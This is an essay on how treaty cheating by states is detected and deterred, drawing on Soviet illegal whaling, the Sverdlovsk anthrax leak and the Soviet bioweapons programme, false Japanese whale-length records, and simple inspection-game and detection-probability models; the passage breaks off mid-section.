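Several weak clues can make a strong case for cheating, even when each has a plausible innocent explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that someone first puts the probability of cheating at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns of five unrelated clues, each twice as likely if there is cheating as if there is not. The odds become 32 to 9, a probability of 78 per cent. The real clues were not all unrelated, and they would not have revealed the scale of the cheating. An observer who was sure that the Soviet fleets cheated might have guessed that they hid a few hundred whales a year, but in some seasons they hid thousands.

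### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The main public clue to the weapons programme was an anthrax outbreak that killed dozens of people in April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Western newspapers and magazines reported it early in 1980. Later that year Soviet journals attributed it to people eating meat from infected animals or handling the animals. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes both the official story and the investigation that disproved it.

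The meat story was plausible. Anthrax had infected animals in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and livestock south of the city had died of it that spring. The authorities also acted as if the story were true, putting up posters warning against uninspected meat and burning any they found in vehicles entering the city from the south. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees in the worst-hit district, which made more sense if the spores had come through the air, but this could have been simple caution.

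American agencies believed that people had inhaled spores from a military laboratory. US officials also said the plant was mass-producing anthrax, according to The Moscow Times. Some independent scientists found the Soviet account more persuasive than the agencies did. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak presented their figures in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths, all from the intestinal form.

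Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking Moscow for years to let independent scientists visit Sverdlovsk. He and three colleagues who later joined his investigation attended the 1988 meetings. They thought the physicians had made a plausible case but needed better evidence. The high proportion of intestinal cases was suspicious, because anthrax in people usually infects the skin, but it was consistent with the physicians' account, because infected meat would cause the intestinal form.

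### Mapping the victims

Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. By then Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, had reportedly said, without giving details, that the KGB "admitted that our military developments were the cause". The chairman of his committee on biological and chemical disarmament later doubted that the infection had come from the military site.

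The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources:

- a list of 68 dead, which Russian officials had compiled from KGB records in order to compensate their families
- interviews about 43 of the people on that list and nine survivors
- gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
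- hospital lists, and full case histories of five survivors

Preserved tissue did not support an anthrax diagnosis for three of the 68 people on the official list, so they probably died of something else. The autopsy notes added one unidentified man, which made 66 deaths. A later review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, mentions witnesses who put the toll at about 105 and an article that put it as high as a thousand. Some deaths may be missing from the official list, but it looks fairly complete. It included 41 of the 42 people in the autopsy notes and 46 of the 48 recorded as dead in the hospital lists.

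The team next used home and work addresses to work out where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. This group included survivors, and it matches the number of dead only by coincidence. Sixty of the patients had worked, lived or attended army classes in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them there.

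Five army reservists helped the team date the release. They lived and worked elsewhere but had attended daytime classes at a base next to Compound 19 from Monday 2 April. If they breathed in the spores there, the release cannot have happened before that day. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. The city airport's weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening on 2 April. It blew from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of the airport's reports for the rest of the month.

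Livestock had died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, so it could hardly explain why the victims had all been in a narrow strip on one Monday, or why sheep died in villages farther along the same line. Evidence the pathologists published in 1993 also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

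The committee chairman had objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases beside the compound than farther away. The team answered that a cloud widens as it travels. In their model, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind, but the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only 4 because the wider cloud reached more people.

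Meselson and his colleagues also estimated the size of the leak, using a ceramics workshop about 2.8 kilometres downwind where about 2 per cent of the workers had fallen ill. They began with an American estimate that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them, and used experiments on monkeys to judge how widely individuals differ. The dose that would kill the most sensitive 2 per cent is then

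log₁₀(dose) = log₁₀(8,000) − 2.05 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.97,

or about nine spores. Here 2.05 is how many standard deviations below the average the most sensitive 2 per cent begin, and 0.7 measures how steeply deaths rise with the dose. Working back through their model of the cloud, they calculated a release of about four billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. Other assumptions gave a figure 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

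A leak that small could have come from a laboratory, so it does not prove that the compound was making weapons. Officials at the compound claimed that they had been developing a better vaccine, which the Biological Weapons Convention allowed. The study left open what the compound was doing and why the spores escaped. Meselson called the findings "definitive proof". They proved where the anthrax came from and that the Soviet explanation was false, but they did not by themselves prove a breach of the treaty.

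Alibek later told PBS Frontline that the cause was an exhaust filter that workers had forgotten to replace. He also said that deaths could have reached the hundreds of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city, but this looks exaggerated. At the ceramics factory's illness rate of between 1 and 2 per cent, a city of 1.2 million would have had 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

### Two defectors

Defectors had already exposed the weapons programme by the time the Sverdlovsk study appeared in November 1994. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran the programme's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while visiting France. As director, he had to know what the institute was for and whom it served, which the secrecy rules could hide from a technician.

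A defector can lie or exaggerate to please his hosts, so it helped that Alibek, a more senior defector, gave the Americans a second account after he left for the United States in 1992. Yeltsin had already admitted that the programme existed, so Alibek mainly added detail. He was not always right, as his claims about missiles show, but the Central Committee papers confirm the main point, that the programme was offensive.

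Witnesses mattered more for exposing the weapons programme than they would have for the falsified whale catches, because a foreigner who saw a fermenter would have needed to be told what it was for.

### The whale records in the potato cellar

The scientists on the whaling fleets had known for decades that the catch figures were false. They had to sign a KGB pledge never to release their data, according to Science. Mikhalev and some colleagues complained to the authorities, who stopped his pay for eight months. A deputy minister later set up a commission to investigate, and its report blamed no one. The protests stayed within the Soviet system, so other governments learned nothing from them.

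The secret came out through a request for data on right whale foetuses. Peter Best, a South African biologist, wanted to study pregnancy in southern right whales but had found records of only 13 foetuses. The species had been off limits to whalers since 1935. Either Best or his American colleague Robert Brownell asked Alexey Yablokov, the Russian biologist, for help. Accounts differ on who asked and on whether it was in 1990 or 1992. Yablokov offered data on 150 foetuses in one account and several hundred in the other. Even 150 meant that Soviet whalers must have killed a thousand or more of the protected whales.

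Brownell had known Yablokov since 1967, when Yablokov showed him around Moscow for three days. He arranged for Yablokov, by then Yeltsin's science adviser, to address a conference of marine mammal scientists in Galveston, Texas, in December 1993. The editors of Berzin's memoir write that Yablokov made "what amounted to a national confession" to 1,500 people. Yablokov did not yet know the true catch totals.

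Much of the detail came from Dmitry Tormosov, the former inspector, who was supposed to let colleagues burn the whale passports of the *Yuri Dolgorukiy* fleet. In Homans's account, he quietly told them to save the forms, and moved the collection to his potato cellar when it grew to tens of thousands of pages. Science reports that he removed the pages one at a time from a ministry laboratory. The collection contained more than 57,000 passports, and the catch data set that researchers now use for the fleet covers 51,476 whales.

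Other evidence survived by luck. In 1995 Berzin sent Brownell the manuscript of his memoir, but Brownell could not read Russian and had no money for a translation. It lay in his desk for about a decade before Yulia Ivashchenko translated it. In 2013 she found thousands of pages of whaling reports that the Soviet state had kept in an archive in Vladivostok. She and Clapham had assumed the reports had been shredded.

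### How Soviet records exposed Japan

Tormosov's passports later became evidence against Japan. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared the true lengths of sperm whales killed by the *Yuri Dolgorukiy* in the Southern Hemisphere with the lengths Japan reported for its own catch there. The table shows how many whales were at least 11.6 metres long, the minimum legal length until 1972. The later Japanese figures run to 1979 and the later Soviet ones to 1975.

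| Sperm whales | Japan, reported | *Yuri Dolgorukiy*, true |
|---|---|---|
| Females, 1960–71 | 5,686 of 5,799 (98.1%) | 153 of 5,536 (2.8%) |
| Females, from 1972 | 152 of 1,665 (9.1%) | 171 of 4,153 (4.1%) |
| Males, 1960–71 | 10,433 of 10,479 (99.6%) | 6,514 of 8,655 (75.3%) |

Japanese whalers reported catching 37 times as many females of legal size as the Soviet fleet, although the two total catches were about equal. They also reported that 88.5 per cent of all their females were between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long. Lengths in a natural population do not cluster so tightly, and the Soviet lengths followed an ordinary bell-shaped curve.

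Male and female sperm whales live in different waters, but hunting location is unlikely to explain the difference, because both fleets caught nearly all their females north of 50° South. A Japanese preference for larger animals is also an unlikely explanation, because Soviet crews, whose plan rewarded weight, sought large whales too. Japan's figures for males were equally odd. Between 30° and 40° South, where many young males live, Japan reported catching 3,660 males, all but 27 of them of legal size.

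The fall from 98.1 to 9.1 per cent after 1971 cannot show how much the observers achieved, because the minimum length for sperm whales was also lowered to 9.2 metres in 1972, the year they arrived. Japanese whalers could then legally take smaller females, so they no longer had a reason to overstate their lengths. The comparison for 1960 to 1971 does not depend on this fall and is enough to show that the reported lengths were false.

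The comparison cannot show how many whales Japan killed, or whether officials also changed the recorded sex of the whales. *What's the catch?*, an earlier study that made the same comparison for the North Pacific, found the Japanese lengths there just as hard to believe. Nobody has produced true records from the Japanese factory fleets. Scientists could correct some of Japan's coastal figures only because retired company staff and biologists had kept the original records.

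### How long the secrets lasted

The table gives the detection lag for each violation, and for the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

| What the government or whalers hid | Start | Exposure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons programme, from foreign governments | March 1975, when the treaty took effect | Pasechnik's defection, October 1989 | 14½ years |
| Soviet weapons programme, from the public | March 1975 | Yeltsin's admission, 1992 | 17 years |
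| Cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak | April 1979 | Meselson's study, November 1994 | 15½ years |
| Soviet illegal whaling | November 1948 | Yablokov's speech, December 1993 | 45 years |
| Smaller Soviet falsification under observers | 1972 | A paper by Mikhalev and two colleagues, 2009 | 37 years |
| False Japanese lengths in the Southern Hemisphere | 1962 at the latest | Clapham and Ivashchenko's study, 2016 | 54 years |

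The whaling lag is still about 45 years if one counts to Yablokov's note in *Nature* in early 1994. In both Soviet cases, the clues appeared long before the proof. The Sverdlovsk outbreak came four years after the weapons treaty took effect, and Pasechnik defected ten years after the outbreak. For the whales, 28 years passed between Chittleborough's paper and Yablokov's speech.

Far more people knew the whaling secret, but it lasted longer, partly because no insider took it abroad. Whalers visited foreign ports under escort, and a sailor who talked would have risked his career to report something that few foreigners cared about. Yablokov revealed the secret 21 years after the large illegal catches had ended.

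These lags may also understate how long a secret can last. Yablokov could speak openly only because the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the same collapse let Meselson's team into Sverdlovsk. If the state had survived, both secrets might have lasted much longer. The table also omits any breach that is still hidden, because its lag is not yet known.

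## What other governments did once they suspected or knew

Exposure hurts a cheating government only if other governments act on it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Governments were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing mainly about how to detect secret explosions. Iklé wrote that a country thinking of cheating would also consider how the others would react if they caught it, and would go ahead if it expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" their reaction.

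Iklé had sorted the possible reactions a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for the research organisation RAND. World opinion might turn against the cheat, and the injured country might respond politically. It might also take military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would deter cautious governments more than adventurous ones. They would also be hard to keep up, because the injured country might have policies that mattered more to it than punishing a past breach.

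Returning to the situation before the treaty is a weak deterrent to cheating. A government that secretly breaks a test ban gains if nobody catches it, and if it is caught and the others only resume their own tests, it is no worse off than it would have been without a treaty. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter it, the other governments must be willing to leave it worse off than before, even though this means higher defence spending and a more dangerous arms competition for them.

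Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, also points out that the United States saw little value in threatening to retaliate with biological weapons and would not rebuild its arsenal if Russia broke the treaty. Russia therefore did not face even the weak deterrent of a return to the situation before the treaty. Washington could still improve its defences, apply diplomatic and economic pressure, or withhold something else that Moscow wanted.

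### Silence in the Whaling Commission

The whaling nations never reached the stage of choosing a penalty. At meetings in Norway in 1960, Norwegian whalers and officials accused the Soviet Union of cheating. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that nobody raised these charges at the International Whaling Commission, for fear that the Soviet Union would withdraw from its agreements. Norway was then outside the convention and discussing whether to return. It could hardly accuse the Soviet Union of blatant cheating and expect to reach a deal with it on dividing the catch.

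The fear was reasonable given what the other governments knew. They had just seen in the 1959–60 season what happened without an agreed limit, and none of them guessed how much the Soviet fleets were hiding. A Soviet withdrawal might also have ended the restraint of Japan, Britain and the Netherlands, which had some value even if the Soviet fleets were cheating.

But Soviet membership did much less for the agreement than other governments believed. By staying silent, they kept the Soviet Union in the agreement while its fleets were taking far more than their agreed share.

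The Soviet delegation wanted a larger share of the catch, so the other governments could have put pressure on Moscow without accusing it of anything. Japan tried this in 1964, when it made talks on shares depend on the observer rules. But in 1966 the whaling nations raised the Soviet share without getting any checks in return, and so lost their best leverage.

By the time Alexey Yablokov revealed the true catches in 1993, the Soviet Union no longer existed and its last whaling fleet had been idle for six years. The Commission could still correct its data, and according to Clapham, its Scientific Committee accepted a revised record of Southern Hemisphere catches. Former Soviet biologists helped Western colleagues reconstruct the figures, but Berzin's editors write that people who had led the illegal whaling destroyed much of the true data. They also noted in 2008 that the Russian government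 still rarely discussed the subject officially and wanted to review any interpretation of what it called "alternative catch data".

Neither the Commission nor the Russian government penalised anyone for the illegal whaling. Two prominent men in the industry were punished for other reasons. Alexei Solyanik lost his command after a newspaper exposed how he treated his crew. Clapham and Ivashchenko recount that the Soviet state executed Ritov, the deputy fisheries minister whose inquiry had blamed no one, for corruption. Russia also kept all its rights under the convention. It never withdrew the Soviet objection to the 1982 moratorium, so it could legally resume commercial whaling.

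### American accusations in the 1980s

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration, unlike the whaling nations, publicly accused Soviet forces and their allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. The best-known allegation concerned "yellow rain", which officials took to be a toxin sprayed from aircraft. Matthew Meselson, who later led the Sverdlovsk investigation, argued that the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings.

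The administration failed to convince other governments, and Roberts writes that many friendly ones concluded they could not trust American evidence. This made it harder for Washington to persuade them of anything else, including its correct claim that the Sverdlovsk anthrax had come from a military laboratory. Allied governments also had a selfish reason to doubt the evidence, since disputing it was easier than joining in a punishment.

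Politics inside the United States made matters worse. Roberts describes opponents of arms control who took every violation as proof that treaties with the Soviet Union were a delusion. Some supporters ignored the allegations because they thought the accusers wanted to destroy the treaties. Neither group had much reason to judge a particular charge on its merits.

American pressure did succeed in another case. The Soviet Union had built a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences forbade it. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Washington told Moscow that new agreements on strategic nuclear arms would be impossible unless it corrected the violation in a way the Americans could verify. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar.

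The radar differed from the biological weapons programme in two ways. It was a huge fixed structure that American satellites could photograph, so Moscow could not deny that it existed. The United States also made the strategic arms treaty, which both governments wanted, conditional on resolving the radar dispute. In its 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the US government credited the improvements it saw to its "uncompromising demand for strict adherence" to treaties. The biological weapons programme was still running when that report appeared.

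### The protests to Gorbachev

Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in October 1989 gave Britain and the United States their first account of the programme from a senior insider. The two governments then protested jointly and in private, asking the Soviet government to end the programme. Leitenberg dates this protest to mid-March 1990, but other accounts give May. May is more likely because Leitenberg himself begins his count of high-level approaches then, and Lev Zaikov sent Gorbachev his memorandum about the programme that month. If the protest had arrived in March, Gorbachev would apparently have waited about two months for a written briefing on a very serious accusation.

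Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen approaches between May 1990 and July 1991. President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, their foreign ministers and ambassadors, and other senior officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, about the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied to Bush, Thatcher and James Baker, the US secretary of state, that it existed, although he knew about it.

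The two sides also arranged visits to each other's suspected facilities. According to the *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, Soviet officials denied every violation during the visits to their sites. After visiting the United States, they accused the Americans of still working on offensive weapons. Ken Alibek, who was in the Soviet group, came home convinced that the American programme had ended long before.

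These visits could not settle the dispute, because Soviet officials had time to prepare and offered an innocent purpose for anything that looked suspicious. The visits also gave the officials material for a counter-accusation. In Iklé's terms, the officials were circumventing the reaction.

The sources disagree on whether Gorbachev wanted to stop the programme. NTI cites reports that he tried to shut it down but failed because he had limited control over the military and the Politburo. Leitenberg points out that Gorbachev was siding with the hardliners during this period. The Politburo's 1986 plan to destroy the stockpiles but keep the programme suggests that he cared more about not being caught than about complying. By 1990 he may also have been too weak to enforce a different decision.

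### Why London and Washington kept quiet

NTI notes that Washington publicly accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention in its 1990 compliance report and again at the treaty's 1991 review conference. But the two governments made their direct appeals to Gorbachev in private and did not publish what Pasechnik had told them, so the treaty's other members heard another American accusation without the best evidence for it.

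Neither Leitenberg nor NTI explains this choice, but the circumstances suggest several reasons. In 1990 Gorbachev was negotiating German reunification while the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance in Eastern Europe, fell apart. He also faced food shortages, independence movements in the Baltic republics and Georgia, and Yeltsin's challenge for power. Western leaders wanted his cooperation and presumably feared that a public scandal would strengthen the hardliners, who did attempt a coup in August 1991. The Bush administration also wanted a strategic arms treaty, which the Senate might have rejected if it had learned how extensively Moscow was breaking another.

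Given what the two governments knew in the summer of 1990, discretion was a sound choice. German reunification would change the balance of power in Europe. The proposed strategic arms treaty covered thousands of nuclear warheads that could reach American cities, while Soviet aircraft could not carry germ weapons to the continental United States. Private talks also gave Gorbachev a chance to close the programme without public humiliation.

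The choice became harder to defend as the denials continued. Germany reunited in October 1990, and by the following summer repeated private appeals had achieved nothing. Washington could have made the strategic arms treaty conditional on opening the biological weapons sites, as it had done over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and could have done so privately. Neither Leitenberg nor NTI reports that it set such a condition. Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July 1991, the month Leitenberg's count of approaches ends.

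A condition of that kind might still have failed. Gorbachev could give orders about one radar and prove with a photograph that his officials had obeyed. Proving that dozens of laboratories had stopped forbidden work would have been much harder, especially when his own generals were lying to him. Refusing to sign would also have delayed cuts in nuclear weapons that the United States wanted for its own safety. Iklé had foreseen that an injured country might put its long-term policies ahead of punishing a breach, and the United States had good reason to do so in this case.

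### Yeltsin's promises and the Trilateral Statement

As leader of an independent Russia, Boris Yeltsin had less reason to protect the secret, since he could blame the programme on his predecessors. In 1992 he admitted that it had existed, and in April of that year he issued a decree banning offensive work. He also promised Bush and the British prime minister that he would abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it.

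Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin apparently thought a decree would be enough to end the programme. He did not dismiss the officers who had advised him in January 1992 to continue it. According to NTI, many of the military officials who had run the Soviet programme took control of the Russian biodefence programme and of the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament. Anyone asking whether Russia had stopped therefore had to rely on officials with a personal interest in the answer.

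Further defectors told Western officials that the work was continuing. In September 1992, Britain and the United States used these reports to get Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. The statement let foreign experts visit biological sites to check compliance, which the Biological Weapons Convention had never allowed. NTI lists reciprocal visits to non-military sites among the statement's provisions. Leitenberg says Russia also agreed to open the Ministry of Defence's biological weapons facilities. The three governments never agreed on how the military visits would work, so Russia had accepted them in principle but still controlled when they would happen.

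Russian negotiators dragged out the talks from 1993 until they ended in 1996. NTI attributes their failure to problems with the site visits, the lack of agreement on military sites, doubts about Russia's openness, and the difficulty of keeping leaders interested while they had other urgent business. President Bill Clinton and his senior officials repeatedly appealed to Yeltsin, but Leitenberg says Yeltsin had long since lost interest.

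By this time Western governments had less reason for caution, because the Cold War was over and Russia needed Western money. But those governments also needed Russia's help to secure thousands of nuclear weapons after the Soviet collapse, and a confrontation over a few laboratories might have put that help at risk. In Iklé's terms, the Russian military absorbed the reaction by waiting until other governments turned their attention to something else.

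### How aid opened the civilian sites

After diplomatic pressure had failed, the United States and the European Union paid to convert former Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture weapons sites to peaceful work. According to Leitenberg, these programmes gave foreigners access to the sites and assurance that the work there was now legitimate research and business.

The institutes had good reason to accept, because the state had stopped paying for weapons work on the old scale and foreign grants could keep a laboratory open and its staff employed. Visitors who came regularly to manage a project would learn much more than a delegation on a single prepared tour. The Ministry of Defence still funded its own laboratories and had little need of foreign grants, so the offer gave it no reason to open them.

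Aid also helped to keep the expertise from spreading. Leitenberg says that apparently almost none of this expertise reached other countries' weapons programmes. NTI reports that analysts still worry about the security of Russia's collections of dangerous microbes and about other countries recruiting former weapons scientists. Most international aid to reduce the dangers left by the Soviet arsenal went to nuclear projects.

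The aid programmes opened up institutes whose main customer had already largely disappeared. Their success does not show that aid could have ended the weapons programme in the 1980s, when the Soviet state was paying for it generously and had no reason to let foreigners in.

### Russia's compliance today

Roberts wrote in 2001 that governments had rarely brought a violator back into compliance except through a change of regime, as in Russia. This example holds for the civilian institutes, but less clearly for the military ones. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main Ministry of Defence laboratories were still closed to outsiders, who could not know whether offensive work continued there or on what scale. He added that it was still unknown whether or when the Soviet programme had definitively ended.

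Leitenberg was also troubled by remarks Vladimir Putin made in early 2012, when he was prime minister and running for president. Putin said Russia needed to develop weapons based on "genetic" principles, along with radiation, geophysical and "psychophysical" weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid genetic weapons, and by 2014 the Russian government had neither withdrawn nor clarified the statement. The list appeared in a newspaper article and mixed real technologies with speculative ones, so it is weak evidence of a programme.

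In its April report on other countries' compliance with arms control agreements, the State Department (2025) included Russia, China, North Korea and Iran in the biological section. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department warned that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran raised concerns about adherence to the convention. This is milder than its findings on Russia from 2021 to 2024, when it assessed that the country had an offensive biological weapons programme and was violating Articles I and II of the convention.

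Russia denies this. According to NTI, its government says that it has no stockpile of biological weapons and does no illegal development or production.

The State Department keeps much of the intelligence behind its findings secret, so other governments have to decide how far to trust its judgement, as they did over yellow rain and Sverdlovsk. The closed laboratories are not proof of a violation, because armies also keep foreigners out of lawful defence work. Russia's past makes the American charge more believable, but the evidence that could settle it is probably in buildings no foreign inspector has been allowed to enter.

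## When secret cheating pays, in numbers

In Iklé's account, a government considering cheating weighs what it would gain against the chance that others will catch it and how they would respond. A short formula combines these three factors. It is cruder than Coe and Vaynman's inequality, and its symbols have different meanings.

Suppose that cheating brings a government g a year more than keeping the agreement would. Each year the other parties catch it with probability p. If they do, it loses L and the cheating ends. If they don't, it faces the same choice a year later, and it values next year's results at a fraction d of this year's. The value of cheating for as long as possible, V, is this year's expected result plus the discounted value of carrying on:

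V = g − pL + d(1 − p)V.

Solving for V gives

V = (g − pL) ÷ (1 − d(1 − p)).

The denominator is always positive, so cheating is worthwhile whenever g is greater than pL. The discount factor d affects the size of the result but not its sign. If g = 1, p = 7 per cent and d = 0.95, cheating is worth 5.6 when L is 5 and −3.4 when L is 20. The break-even penalty is g ÷ p, or about 14 years of gains in this example. With a constant p, exposure takes 1 ÷ p years on average, so the break-even penalty equals the total gain the cheat can expect before then.

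In both Soviet cases p was small. If the detection lags were typical, p was about 1 ÷ 14.5, or 7 per cent a year, for the weapons programme, and 1 ÷ 45, or 2 per cent a year, for the whales. These values are rough because each comes from a single event. Other governments imposed almost no penalty in either case, so L was also close to zero.

Soviet leaders probably expected a larger L than that, or they would not have worked so hard at secrecy. Whaling gives a rough idea of how large. With an observer aboard, p for a big illegal catch was close to 1, so cheating would have been worthwhile only if g was greater than L. The mass killing stopped, which suggests that officials expected to lose more from exposure than they would gain from a year of illegal whaling. Before 1972, when p was 2 per cent a year, the same officials would have been deterred only if they expected to lose 45 years' gains.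 This is a loose estimate, because whales had become scarce by 1972 and g had probably fallen.

The loss also has to fall on the person who decides. Ishkov, the fisheries minister, knew that the whales would run out after he had left office, so most of L would have fallen on others. Delay also reduces the weight of a loss. With d at 0.95, a penalty that comes ten years later counts for only about 60 per cent of its size.

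### A prize at the end of the work

Whalers brought home a catch every season, but a new weapon may be worth nothing until it works. Suppose a cheat has to work in secret for T years and then collects a prize W, after which exposure can no longer hurt it. Its chance of staying hidden that long is (1 − p)^T. Leaving out discounting and the cost of the work, cheating pays when

(1 − p)^T × W > (1 − (1 − p)^T) × L.

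The table shows how large the prize must be, as a multiple of L, before cheating pays.

| Chance of detection each year | 18 months of hidden work | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 7% | 0.12 | 0.44 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31 | 1,023 |

With a 7 per cent chance of being caught each year, a ten-year project is worthwhile only if the prize is slightly larger than the penalty. An 18-month project is worthwhile if the prize is about a ninth of the penalty.

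A short agreement therefore needs much better monitoring than a permanent one. To have a chance C of exposing a cheat within T years, the other parties need

p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/T).

A useful benchmark is the International Atomic Energy Agency's aim, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), of about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. For the same chance of exposure within 14½ years, the time the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden, p must be about 15 per cent a year. For exposure within 18 months, it must be about 78 per cent a year, or 12 per cent a month. Monitoring with p of 15 per cent a year would expose cheating that lasted 18 months only about a fifth of the time.

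If the hidden work takes longer than the agreement lasts, W falls to the value of a head start. At 7 per cent a year, cheating is still worthwhile if that value is more than a ninth of L.

### What a clean record proves

The rule for combining clues also applies when monitors find nothing. If s is the suspicion before a year without findings, the suspicion afterwards is

s(1 − p) ÷ (s(1 − p) + 1 − s).

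If the estimated chance that a party is cheating starts at 30 per cent, and monitoring would catch a tenth of cheats in a year, a year in which it finds nothing lowers the estimate to 28 per cent, because nine cheats in ten would also have gone undetected. If monitoring would catch nine tenths of cheats, the estimate falls to 4 per cent.

Real monitoring also accuses honest governments. The table adds false alarms, assuming that 5 per cent of honest parties set one off each year.

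| Cheats caught in a year | After a clean year, no false alarms | After a clean year, 5% false alarms | After an alarm, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 29% | 46% |
| 90% | 4% | 4% | 89% |

The chance of a false alarm hardly affects the meaning of a clean year, but it matters a great deal when an alarm sounds. With weak monitoring, an alarm leaves the odds of cheating close to even. Even with strong monitoring, if a government was only 2 per cent likely to be cheating, an alarm raises that probability to just 27 per cent, so nearly three in four such alarms would be false. People can also give too much weight to their prior beliefs. In early 2003 Alibek said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*, but nobody found any biological ones.

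A long clean record can also mislead. Suppose a government thought in March 1975 that there was a 30 per cent chance of a secret Soviet programme, and had a 7 per cent chance each year of catching it if it existed. Without the Sverdlovsk outbreak or any other clue, the government would have correctly lowered its estimate to 13 per cent by March 1989, while the programme was still running.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If the other parties punish every alarm, an honest government loses L with some probability f each year, so the extra risk from cheating is only p − f. Over a single year, cheating then pays when

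g > (p − f)L.

If the yearly chance of detecting cheating (p) is 7 per cent and the yearly chance of a false alarm (f) is 5 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 50 years of gains from cheating, compared with 14 years if there were no false alarms. False alarms are less of a problem in short agreements. At 5 per cent a year, an honest party has a 52 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 14½ years, but only a 7 per cent chance in 18 months.

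### How often to inspect

So far p has been a given number, but inspectors can choose how often to look. Game theorists study this choice with inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model of an inspector checking whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. The subject grew out of disarmament problems in the 1960s and now also covers auditing and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

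The simplest version has one round. The government either complies, which gains it nothing, or cheats. The inspector either visits or stays away. A cheat gains g if there is no visit and loses L if there is one. If the inspector visits with probability x, cheating is worth (1 − x)g − xL on average, which is zero when

x = g ÷ (g + L).

If the penalty is four times the gain, a visit one time in five is enough. If the penalty equals the gain, the inspector has to visit half the time, and if there is no penalty, every time. The yearly model gave a different threshold, g ÷ L, because there the cheat kept its gains for the year in which it was caught, whereas here the visit comes in time to stop the violation.

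Suppose an inspection also costs the inspector c, and prevents damage D if the government is cheating. An inspector who was sure of compliance would skip the visit to save money, and the government could then cheat safely. In the only stable outcome, the inspector visits with probability g ÷ (g + L) and the government cheats with probability c ÷ D. A heavier penalty therefore leads to fewer visits but doesn't reduce cheating, because c ÷ D doesn't depend on the penalty.

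The inspector can avoid this result by committing in advance to visit slightly more often than g ÷ (g + L). A government that knows this does better by complying, though the inspector still has to make the visits. This is an argument for writing the number of inspections into a treaty rather than leaving each one to someone's judgement.

Inspectors who miss some cheating have to visit more often. If a visit reveals cheating only with probability s, the required inspection rate rises to g ÷ (s(g + L)). When the penalty L equals the gain g and s is 40 per cent, the required rate is 125 per cent, so even a permanent observer would not deter the cheat. A Japanese observer who ignored small violations on a Soviet factory ship was unlikely to reveal them, so s was low for those violations however long he stayed aboard.

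An inspector watching several governments has to divide visits among them. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) uses game theory to look for a distribution that deters violations of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the one-round formula, a state that would lose nine times its gain from cheating if caught needs a visit 10 per cent of the time, and one that would lose only as much as it gained needs a visit 50 per cent of the time. Visiting both equally often would waste visits on the state with more to lose, but visiting one more often may look like an accusation.

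### How long insiders keep a secret

Insiders, not inspectors, exposed both Soviet programmes, so their number may be a better guide to p than the number of visits. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this to show that many popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need too many people to stay secret. If N insiders each have a chance r of leaking in a year, and any leak ends the secret, then

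chance of exposure within t years = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − r)^N)).

Grimes estimated r from three scandals, assuming that each secret had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out:

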